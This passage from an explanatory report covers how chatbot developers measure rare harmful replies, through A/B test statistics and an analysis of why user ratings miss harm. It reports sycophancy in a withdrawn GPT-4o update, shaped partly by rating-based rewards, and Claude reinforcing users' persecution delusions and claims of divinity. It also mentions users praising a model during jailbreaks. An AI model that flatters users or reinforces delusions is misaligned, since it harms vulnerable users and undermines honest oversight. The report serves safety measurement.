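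Leaving out harm that the intervention couldn't have affected is safer. Suppose the intervention is a filter on users' messages, and both arms record when the filter would act. Without the filter, half of all harm occurs in conversations where it would act, and the filter prevents all of that harm. Counting only the harm in those conversations reduces the number of turns needed per arm from 940,000 to about 310,000, if turns are independent, because the other half of the harm adds noise but doesn't contribute to the difference between the arms. Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2023), in *From Augmentation to Decomposition*, used a similar idea in 25 Airbnb experiments on search ranking. They set aside the part of each booking that both rankings would have produced almost equally, and the number of significant results rose from four to eight.

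The new version must not influence which users the analysis includes. By the time a filter acts on a user's tenth message, the new version may already have changed the conversation. The analysis can avoid this problem by including, in both arms, everything from the first message on which the filter would act. Lin and Crespo (2026), in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data*, warn more generally that arbitrary measurements taken after the treatment starts can introduce bias.

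Lower variance doesn't always make an experiment more sensitive. Baweja and colleagues reanalysed 13 comparisons at ShareChat, an Indian social media company. Adjusting for pre-experiment metrics reduced the variance by 72% but gave a lower p-value in only 15% of the comparisons. Predictions from decision trees reduced the variance by 46% and gave a lower p-value in 77%. They say the first adjustment did worse because its regression shrank the estimated effect along with the noise.

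### Stopping early

Developers check the results of an experiment as they arrive so that they can stop a harmful version early. Ordinary significance tests don't account for these repeated checks. If two versions are equally harmful and the developer tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. With ten evenly spaced tests, it is 19%.

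Group-sequential designs, which are common in medical trials, fix the number of looks at the data in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at each. With five looks, the Pocock design requires a p-value below 0.016 every time and raises the maximum sample size by about 23%. The O'Brien–Fleming design needs only about 3% more data. Its threshold is close to 0.05 at the last look but extremely strict at the first, which makes it a poor way to watch for harm. If the experiment is planned to end at 71 harmful turns, the first look comes at about 14, and even a 14 to 0 split between the two arms wouldn't be extreme enough to stop.

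An anytime-valid test lets the developer look after every event and stop whenever they like. Lindon and Malek give one for counts. With two equal arms, n harmful events so far and k of them in the new arm, one version of their test calculates

O = 2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. O is the odds that the arms differ, starting from even odds and treating every possible ratio between them as equally plausible (technically, a uniform prior on the new arm's share of events). The developer stops when O reaches 20. If the arms are really the same, O averages 1 at every point, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the experiment runs.

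The test treats events as independent, but one persistent user could produce eight harmful turns in an afternoon. It is therefore better to count each affected user once, at their first harmful reply. The table shows the resulting boundary alongside the split that an exact 5% test would require if the developer checked the data only once.

| Affected users in one arm | In the other arm, to stop at any time | In the other arm, with a single look |
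|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 29 | 23 |

Being able to stop early reduces the test's power somewhat. If the intervention halves the harm and affected users arrive in exactly the expected two-to-one ratio, the test stops at 60 affected users in one arm and 30 in the other, whereas a single planned test would need about 47 and 24. The test catches a dangerous version much sooner, typically stopping at about 28 and 9 if the new version triples the harm. With one harmful turn per affected user, that takes around 185,000 turns per arm, a fifth of the 940,000 planned for independent turns.

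A false alarm about harm usually causes only a delay, so a developer may reasonably accept more of them. If the developer stops the experiment when O reaches 5, the chance of a false alarm is at most 20%, and five affected users in the new arm with none in the old are enough to stop it. For the most serious harms, one confirmed case may justify stopping without any test.

Software engineers use these methods in canary tests, in which some users get a new release before everyone else. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) describes a large streaming company's test of new code that was meant to speed up playback but had a bug that made playback crash. The analysis used only the times of customer support calls in each arm, and it detected the difference almost immediately. A rare harmful reply gives a much weaker signal than a crash,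 and the developer can't act on it until a grader has labelled it.

### Many kinds of harm at once

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. If a new version changes none of them, 20 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test uses a 0.25% level. In the running example, this raises the required sample from 1.8 million to 3.5 million turns per arm.

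Whether the developer needs to correct for testing several metrics depends on the launch rule. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain Spotify's rules in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. If an improvement in any one of several metrics is enough to launch a change, every extra metric is another chance to launch something useless, so the experimenter has to correct for that. Spotify also has guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. If a launch requires every guardrail to pass its non-inferiority test, the significance level needs no correction, because a change that breaches any margin can launch only if it wrongly passes the test for that metric.

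But a new version that is exactly as safe as the old one then has only about a 1% chance of passing all of twenty independent tests with 80% power each. To guarantee 80% power for the whole set, the developer needs 99% power for each test. Ruling out a 20% rise then takes about 950 harmful turns per arm in every category instead of 370. For a harm that occurs in 5 per 100,000 turns, that means 19 million turns per arm, before any design effect.

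Adding the categories gives larger counts but hides changes in the rarest harms. The rates for the 11 kinds of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 Thinking add up to about 312 per 100,000 turns. If unsafe replies on self-harm doubled, the total would rise by only about 1%. A developer can keep the experiment manageable by choosing one or two main categories in advance and setting margins for the others based on how serious those harms are.

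### What a short test misses

Many chatbots remember earlier conversations, so a user who moves to the new version brings memories and unfinished conversations from the old one. This can make the two arms look more alike than the versions are. Waiting a week or two after assignment before measuring gives the arms time to diverge. A short test also misses the later parts of very long conversations, where some safeguards may weaken.

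Other harms build up slowly. Williams and colleagues' emotional reliance category, which covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the chatbot, had a measured rate of 32.1 per 100,000 turns. A grader can count such replies within a week, but the dependence may take months to develop. Keeping a small group of users on the old version for several months would give the developer some evidence about these effects, though it would withhold any safety improvement from that group.

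Users who leave can make a version look safer than it is. Suppose 1% of users receive 40% of the harmful replies, and half of them switch to another product because a stricter version annoys them. The harm rate falls by about 20%, even though no reply has become safer and the users who left may be getting the same help elsewhere. The developer should check whether certain kinds of users leave one arm more often than the other.

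A sample ratio mismatch, in which the arms don't contain the planned proportions of users, is a sign of a different fault. Lindon and Malek mention an experiment that accidentally removed users from the new arm, with a probability that depended on their outcomes. If a chatbot's logging system discarded conversations that a safety system had interrupted, it could remove exactly the cases the developer wanted to count.

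The standard analysis also assumes that one user's version doesn't affect anyone else. This can fail when people share a group chat, or when someone finds a way around the old version's safeguards and posts it where users in both arms can try it. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) studies this problem, known as interference, in simulated ride-hailing data from New York, where paying drivers to work in some areas can draw them away from neighbouring ones. In one scenario, 16% of the plans chosen by a rule that used the estimates without adjustment exceeded the limit on losses to underserved areas, compared with 0.06% for a rule that allowed for spillovers and sampling error.

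One remedy is to assign whole groups, such as workplaces, to the same arm. This can require a much larger sample. With 50 users per workplace, 20 turns each and a correlation of only 0.005 between turns, the design effect is 6, and the running example needs about 5.6 million turns per arm. Another remedy is a switchback, in which everyone alternates between the versions over short periods. It suits ride-hailing better than chatbots, because chatbots' memories and long conversations carry over from one period to the next.

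### What production experiments count as success

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested new models for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test lasted seven days, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm. The main measures of success were engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the product, and engagement depth, which reflects how much they used it if they used it at all. Seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Before deployment, a model had to pass automated safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies.

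Depth has the weakness Jin and Ba describe, since a model that drives casual users away can raise it. Reporting breadth as well makes this easier to notice. But neither measure can show whether harmful replies have become more common, and a user's growing dependence on the chatbot would count as success on both. If greater depth means more turns, a model with an unchanged harm rate per turn could give each active user up to 19% more harmful replies. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when users in A/B tests seemed to like a GPT-4o update that the company soon withdrew because it was too flattering.

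## What user ratings and reports leave out

Users complain about a harmful reply only if they read the harmful part, recognise it as harmful, object to it, know where to complain and take the trouble to do so. Suppose 90% of users who receive a harmful reply read the harmful part, half of those recognise it as harmful, 40% of those object, 70% of those know about the thumbs-down button and 5% of those press it. The developer then receives complaints about roughly 0.6% of harmful replies. At 5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, that is about one complaint per 3.2 million turns.

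These percentages are invented, and the real ones surely differ from one kind of harm to another. If every harm lost the same share of complaints, a developer could still tell from complaints which harms were most common. The table gives a rough judgement, not a measurement, of which harms lose the largest share.

| Harm | Step that probably stops most complaints | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security hole in generated code | Seeing it | Few users read the code line by line |
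| Abuse written about someone else | Seeing it | The target is not in the conversation |
| Fabricated facts | Recognising it | The reply looks like a correct one |
| Support for a delusion | Recognising it | The reply agrees with what the user believes |
| Flattery, emotional dependence | Objecting | The user enjoys it |
| Requested help with violence | Objecting | The user wanted it |
| Unsafe advice about suicide | Objecting or pressing the button | The user may have wanted the advice, or may be in no state to report it |
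| Unprompted insults | Pressing the button | The user can simply leave |

### From reading a reply to pressing a button

Many users don't read replies closely. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding and research. One gave replies a "gut check" instead of reading every line, and another copied and pasted them when short of time. Checking a reply's facts takes more effort than reading it closely, because the user has to look outside the conversation.

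There is some evidence that users are pleased when a chatbot gives them help it should have refused. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of user messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. From each collection, they compared 1,000 messages whose replies had drawn praise with 1,000 random ones. The first group was slightly more toxic in both collections. When they read examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users also used praise to encourage the model during a jailbreak, an attempt to talk it out of its safeguards.

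The difference in toxicity was small, so most praise probably goes to ordinary good replies. But when requests are dangerous, users may rate harmful replies above refusals, since someone who wants instructions for a weapon has more reason to complain about a refusal than about the instructions. Overall, refusals explain little of the negative feedback, because they made up less than 3% of replies in both collections and were about as common among replies that drew criticism as among the rest.

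A user who objects to a response may not know they can complain. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 78 who answered a question about why they had never given feedback in the interface, 35% said they didn't know about the option, which was the most common reason. The survey was meant to reach people who had given feedback, so users in general may well be less likely to know about the option. The five inexperienced users Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed tended to abandon bad conversations because they didn't realise they could give feedback.

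Experienced users often didn't give feedback for a different reason. It took longer than rephrasing the request, starting a new conversation, trying another chatbot or doing the work themselves, so they did those things instead.

### What the button asks for

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked users to report harmful outputs and ran a competition with prizes of $500 in credits. The thumbs-down button also opened a text box with checkboxes for marking a reply as harmful, untrue or unhelpful. But people mainly used these tools to comment on performance. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and only 29% had written a comment. The 152 who had written one most often wanted to contribute to AI development, and social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives.

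A thumbs-down without a comment could mean that a reply was dangerous, wrong, too long or a refusal. The version of the interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied also didn't let users change their feedback later, so a user who liked some medical advice and found out the next week that it was wrong could not take back the thumbs-up.

Better interface design can improve user feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, an interface with six aids to giving feedback, and had 20 people use both it and ordinary ChatGPT. Participants gave more frequent and more useful feedback with the aids. But the aids were meant to help people finish their tasks, and it isn't clear that they would also produce more reports of harm, especially from users who don't object to the harm.

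Changing the feedback button can also distort comparisons over time. If a redesign doubles the share of annoyed users who press it, complaints double even though the model's behaviour is the same. An A/B test avoids this problem only if both arms have the same button.

### How few replies users rate

Figures from Chatterji and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the share of ChatGPT replies that users rate, which they don't report. They sampled one in 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and found about 60,000 replies with both a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating and a later message from the user. Daily traffic grew nearly sixfold over that year. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the sample contained about 45 million replies, and roughly 0.13% of them, or one in 750, met both conditions. The share with any rating must be somewhat higher, because some people rate the last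 reply and leave.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of use of an internal coding chatbot by 372 Google developers, all of whom had made more than ten requests. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations.

The earlier calculation assumed that users rate one in 200 turns, which meant they would rate the harm in the running example about once in 4 million turns. At the estimated rating rate for ChatGPT, 0.13%, they would do so about once in 15 million.

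The ratings may also come from a small group of people. Among Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with one rating per 750 replies unless these respondents were very unusual or overestimated how often they gave ratings. A few habitual raters can easily supply a large share of the ratings. If all users received the same number of replies, and one user in 1,000 rated every reply while everyone else rated one reply in 1,000, about half of all ratings would come from 0.1% of users. Daily users were also more likely than others to press a thumb, so the ratings probably underrepresent the opinions of occasional users.

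Social media platforms have been collecting user reports for longer. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues estimate the prevalence of harmful content by labelling a sample of what users view. They found that, across policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. They don't publish the correlation, but they say that many harms are under-reported, that some users don't report content they seek out, and that rare categories produce too few reports to monitor.

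User reports probably work even less well for chatbots than for public posts. If 5,000 people see a public post and each independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is over 99%. At the same rate, a private chatbot reply with one reader has only a 0.1% chance of being reported, and that reader may be the person who asked for the harmful content.

### Which way the ratings lean

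Users of ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude give mostly positive ratings. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample of ChatGPT ratings, 86% were thumbs-up. This may be somewhat too high for ChatGPT as a whole, because the sample leaves out people who pressed thumbs-down and then left. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 rated Claude interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The monthly share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025.

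Unlike thumbs ratings, comments written in the conversation itself can be mostly negative. At Google, Nam and colleagues classified about 7% of turns as containing negative sentiment and 1% as positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. Users probably write more corrections than praise because a correction may get them a better answer. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down brings no immediate benefit, so it probably attracts people who want to express a feeling.

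Research on online reviews helps explain who leaves feedback. In *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2006) found that 53% of the Amazon products they studied had ratings with two peaks, one high and one low. They explained this with a "brag-and-moan" model, in which customers write reviews only when very pleased or very displeased. The average can then be a rating that few customers would give.

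Sharma, McCain and colleagues similarly warn that Claude's ratings may over-represent both notably helpful and notably bad conversations. Ratings can still miss harmful replies, because users don't always experience them as bad. For example, a summary that is competent except for an invented reference seems ordinary and satisfactory to the user, and people seldom rate such replies.

Even when users complain about a harm, their complaints may be hard to find among the other negative ratings. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, a rating share of 0.13%, with 14% of ratings negative, would produce about 480,000 thumbs-downs a day. With the invented percentages at the start of this section, the harm in the running example would account for about 830 of them, or fewer than one in 500.

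### Reading the next message instead

Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than ratings. A user who rephrases a request, corrects a mistake or asks for something missing indicates that the last reply fell short. Liu and colleagues labelled user messages after the first in about 110 conversations. They found feedback in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, 109 of 111 messages contained it. Nearly all the feedback was negative.

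These shares are much higher than in other work. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite a dataset called WildFeedback, in which only 3.89% of about a million conversations contain feedback. Part of the gap comes from how Liu and colleagues chose their data. Their LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already identified feedback, and a conversation with a single user message could not count. They also used a broad definition of feedback, under which a request to label a graph's y-axis is negative feedback. Such messages can help improve a product because they show what users wanted and didn't get, but they have little to do with harm.

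Automatic detection of feedback adds more errors. With Liu and colleagues' best instructions, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in fully labelled conversations, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. People did better. Two of the researchers independently labelled about 54 conversations and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on whether a message was feedback, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

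Judging satisfaction is harder than spotting a correction. Chatterji and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the user's next message as a sign of a good, bad or unknown interaction. Its kappa with the majority view of human annotators was 0.14, and the annotators' average kappa with one another was only 0.20. The annotators had not seen the chatbot's reply, which must have made the task harder. When users gave a thumbs-up, the classifier labelled the interaction good 9.5 times as often as bad. When they gave a thumbs-down, it used the two labels about equally often, so it missed much of the dissatisfaction that users had stated outright.

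Nam and colleagues had more success, perhaps because developers at work are blunt. Their classifier agreed with human labels 75% of the time, and it found sentiment in 13 times as many turns as users had rated. At first it often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so they added a step to separate the user's own words from the error log. A safety team would face a similar problem with users in distress, because a classifier could mislabel their despair as dissatisfaction with the chatbot. Nam and colleagues recommend their method for finding conversations to study, not as a complete measure of satisfaction.

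Users' behaviour is also ambiguous when they don't explain it. Conversations with negative sentiment at Google averaged about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, but people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot also have long conversations, and enjoy them. Users may leave because they have their answer or because they are frustrated and want to try something else.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of negative feedback could help train a better model. The feedback helped on a set of short questions written by researchers, but not on longer, more complex ones. Training on praise seemed riskier to them because of the kinds of requests that received it.

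A safety team that relies on a satisfaction measure may also look at the wrong conversations. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, which includes personal reflection and role play, but by only 2.7 to one for technical help. Most personal conversations are presumably harmless, but emotional reliance and reinforced delusions are more likely to arise in them than in requests for technical help.

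### Worrying conversations that users liked

Anthropic's data show this problem most directly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, from Anthropic and two outside institutions, studied how conversations with Claude might disempower people, meaning lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for each of these. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

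In 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, the most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, at 76 per 100,000 conversations. In one group of these conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In another, it told users that they really were prophets or divine beings. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 48 per 100,000 conversations. Signs that a user had acted against their values appeared in 18 per 100,000, often when the user sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it.

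Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The first model kept almost 90% of relevant conversations in a test, and over 95% of the second model's grades were within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as close enough to "severe".

They then looked at a separate set of interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the 79.8% average. So did interactions in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their values or taken on judgements that weren't their own. The method partly explains this contrast, because the researchers often identified those cases from expressions of regret. Still,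 it fits the idea that people complain about a harm once they recognise it. Users who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly went on believing in it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

These results don't show that users preferred the worrying replies because they were worrying. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, and people who trust chatbots may both defer to them and rate them generously. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the pattern, which was consistent across subjects. A developer who looked for worrying conversations among the thumbs-downs would find fewer than in a random sample of rated conversations of the same size. If 15% of the worrying conversations had a thumbs-down, compared with 20% of all rated conversations, their share of the thumbs-downs would be a quarter lower than their share of the ratings.

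Ratings can also produce a misleading trend. The proportion of rated interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during the year, especially after May 2025. Claude may have become more disempowering, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed as the model improved. Suppose 100 rated conversations include 30 complaints about faulty code and three worrying conversations. If better coding removes 20 of the complaints, the same three worrying conversations make up 3.75% of the total instead of 3%.

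Developers also use human preferences to train preference models, which score replies during training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 synthetic prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing replies this way neither reduced the share that were disempowering nor raised it much.

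### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already run into this problem with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

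OpenAI had trained the update by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Among other changes, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It didn't publish an experiment that isolated the ratings' effect.

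Before release, the update did well in offline evaluations. A small A/B test, judged on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, suggested that users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions.

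The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company had monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, so feedback may have helped reveal the problem once everyone had the update.

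The A/B test failed mainly because it measured the wrong thing. OpenAI admits that its tests lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic the model was. More users would only have measured more precisely whether people liked the update. Suppose the update raised the thumbs-up share from 80% to 82%. About 6,000 ratings per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and 60,000 would make detection almost certain, but the sycophantic model would score higher in both tests. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings as a reward, which made them an even weaker check because training had already pushed the model towards getting good ratings.

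With a direct measure of sycophancy, even a small test might have been enough. If the share of clearly sycophantic replies had doubled from 5% to 10%, a reliable grader would have needed to read only about 430 replies per arm for an 80% chance of detecting it. (OpenAI has not published the real shares.)

The experiment would also have lacked the statistical power to detect changes in the rarer and more serious effects. If the update doubled the rate of replies that reinforce delusions from 5 to 10 per 100,000, detecting the change would take about 470,000 turns per arm, even with a perfect grader. The two arms together would contain about 70 such replies, and if users rated 0.13% of replies, they would probably rate none of these.

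OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and promising to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could give direct feedback before a release. This could bring in more detailed comments, but people who volunteer to give feedback are already the most likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

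## Whether ratings can be turned into a rate

Correcting ratings for the way users choose which replies to rate requires knowing how common harm is among the unrated replies, and even millions of ratings don't provide that information. Suppose users rate 1% of turns, and a perfect grader reads all the rated turns and finds that 0.1% of them are harmful. Harmful rated turns then make up 0.001% of all turns. The unrated 99% could be entirely harmless or entirely harmful, so the true rate lies somewhere between 0.001% and just over 99%.

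Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that the width of such worst-case bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing. More traffic doesn't narrow the bounds, because it brings more unrated turns as well as more rated ones. To establish that a rate lies between 5 and 10 per 100,000, the developer would need labels for 99.995% of turns.

The bounds are also too wide to be useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot. If the rate for each version could be anything from almost zero to 99%, the difference could be anything from about −99 to +99 percentage points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on a treatment effect often include zero, and in this setting they always do.

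Assumptions narrow the range quickly. If harm is at most ten times more or less common among unrated turns than among rated ones, the true rate is between 11 and 990 per 100,000. If it is equally common in both, the rate is 100 per 100,000. That last assumption treats outcomes as "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what the outcome is. Manski considers this rarely credible for observational data, and recommends accepting wide bounds when no stronger assumption is credible. However, the statistician Cochran, who helped propose a similar analysis for surveys in 1954, later decided that its error limits were too large to be useful.

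Transcripts can supply some of the missing information. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) studied customers who choose whether to rate a service, and had language models estimate satisfaction from every conversation, rated or not. They assumed that, among customers with the same true opinion, the model's estimate is unrelated to whether they leave a rating. In partly simulated tests on real customer-service dialogues, using these estimates made the bounds about 89% narrower. The same reduction would still leave the range in the example above about 11 percentage points wide.

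Chen and colleagues need this indirect method because only customers know how satisfied they were. When a written rule defines harm, though, a grader can read an unrated reply and label it.

### The error in a self-selected sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the gap between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population:

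error = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ

Here f is the share of turns that users rate, and σ is the standard deviation of harm across all turns, which is √[p(1 − p)] for a harm with rate p. The term ρ is the correlation across all turns between being rated and being harmful, each scored as 1 or 0. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the sample arose, as long as the labels are correct.

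In the running example, p is 5 per 100,000 and σ is 0.00707. If users rate 1% of turns, the middle term is 9.95. A correlation of only 0.001 then produces an error of 7 per 100,000, so the rate among rated turns would be about 12 per 100,000 instead of 5.

A correlation of 0.001 sounds negligible, but for a harm this rare it means that users rate 2.4% of harmful turns and 1% of the rest. The correlation can't exceed 0.07, which it reaches when users rate every harmful turn, and the rated turns then show 500 per 100,000. At the other extreme, a correlation of −0.0007 means that users rate no harmful turns at all. The formula is easier to interpret for rare harms in another form:

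rate among rated turns = true rate × (share of harmful turns rated ÷ share of all turns rated)

Collecting more ratings narrows the confidence interval around the wrong rate without changing this ratio, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox. Ten billion turns, about four days of ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025, would yield 100 million ratings, about 12,000 of them on harmful turns. The usual 95% interval would run from roughly 11.8 to 12.3 per 100,000, although the true rate is 5.

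He measures the loss by the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would give the same mean squared error. It is approximately f / [(1 − f)ρ²], or about 10,100 turns in this example. A random sample of that size would contain 0.5 harmful turns on average.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. In one large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng could estimate the correlation because he knew the actual election result. A chatbot developer can't estimate the equivalent correlation from rated turns alone, because they don't include users who chose not to rate.

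Meng suggests using correlations from past elections as a guide to future ones. A developer could likewise label a large random sample once, calculate how much more or less often users rate harmful turns than other turns, and apply that ratio to later ratings. But this requires measuring the rate directly first, and the ratio may change with the model, the users or the design of the rating button.

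### Counting thumbs-downs without reading them

So far a grader has read every rated reply. A cheaper approach is to watch the total share of turns that get a thumbs-down and hope that it falls when harm falls. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 5% of harmful turns and 0.5% of harmless ones. With p as the harm rate, the total share is

0.005 + 0.045p

Halving the harm from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000 lowers the total thumbs-down rate by 0.0000011, or about one thumbs-down per million turns. The other 5,000 thumbs-downs per million turns are complaints about ordinary faults, and they cause nearly all the random variation. The usual sample-size formula, with the full variance p(1 − p) for each arm, gives about 62 billion turns per arm. That is 66,000 times the 940,000 needed when a perfect grader labels every turn.

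ChatGPT could supply 124 billion turns in about seven weeks at its June 2025 volume, but the result would still be hard to trust. Slightly longer answers from the new version could easily raise the thumbs-down rate on harmless replies from 0.5% to 0.5001%, which alone would cancel nearly all of the expected fall.

### Weighting by the chance of a rating

If some kinds of conversation attract more ratings than others, an analyst can weight each rated turn by 1 divided by its probability of being rated, called its propensity. This method is inverse-propensity weighting. For example, a chatbot might have equal numbers of coding and personal turns, with harm rates of 1 and 9 per 100,000, so the true overall rate is 5 per 100,000. If users rate 2% of coding turns and 0.2% of personal turns, 10 of every 11 ratings are of coding turns, and the harm rate among rated turns is only 1.7 per 100,000.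 Weighting each rated coding turn by 50 and each rated personal turn by 500 brings the estimate back to 5 per 100,000.

The correction works here because users within each group are equally likely to rate harmful and harmless turns. If they rate harmful turns half as often as harmless ones, the weighted estimate falls to 2.5. The analyst wouldn't notice the error, because harmful turns are too rare to affect the overall rating share in either group. Dividing the conversations into finer topics doesn't help if users within each topic still rate harmful replies less often than harmless ones.

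Researchers on recommender systems have met this difficulty too. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) allows the propensity to depend on the rating itself and on things the analyst can't observe. *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) points out that weighting removes the bias only if the analyst knows the true propensities, which are hard to estimate when users choose whether to rate. Small propensities are also a problem, because if users rate one in 10,000 turns of some kind, a single harmful reply among the rated ones counts as 10,000.

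Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested weighting on about 10,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored for quality. They sorted the answers into 18 topics, counted 62.5% as good, and simulated users who rated only some of them. Each topic had its own base rating rate, between 2% and 12%. Users were more likely to rate bad answers than good ones, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum. The table gives the error in the estimated share of good answers, in percentage points.

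| Maximum factor | Raw ratings | Weighted by topic | Model with assumed rating behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting was almost perfect when only the topic affected whether users rated an answer, and poor when the quality of the answer did too. Morandi and Viswanathan explain that, for each topic, an analyst who knows the number of answers has only two other counts, the ratings and the positive ratings. The analyst has to estimate three unknowns from these counts: the share of good answers, how often users rate good answers, and how often they rate bad ones. Many combinations fit the same counts equally well.

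Their remedy, in the last column, is to assume that users rate roughly 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one, with some allowance for error. The 7% is exactly the middle of the range they used to simulate the ratings, so the test was favorable to the model. Over 50 simulations with a maximum factor of 10, the model's 95% intervals always contained the true value, but they were typically about 40 percentage points wide.

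This might be accurate enough for a developer to judge whether most answers are satisfactory. It is not accurate enough to measure a harm that occurs in 5 per 100,000 turns, because even the smallest error in the last column, 4.4 points, is almost 900 times that rate. The simulated users also gave a thumbs-down to every bad answer they rated, while real users may give a harmful answer a thumbs-up. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking the estimate against a small set of labelled answers, but a random sample of 1,000 turns would have only a 5% chance of including even one such harm.

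### Asking a random sample of users

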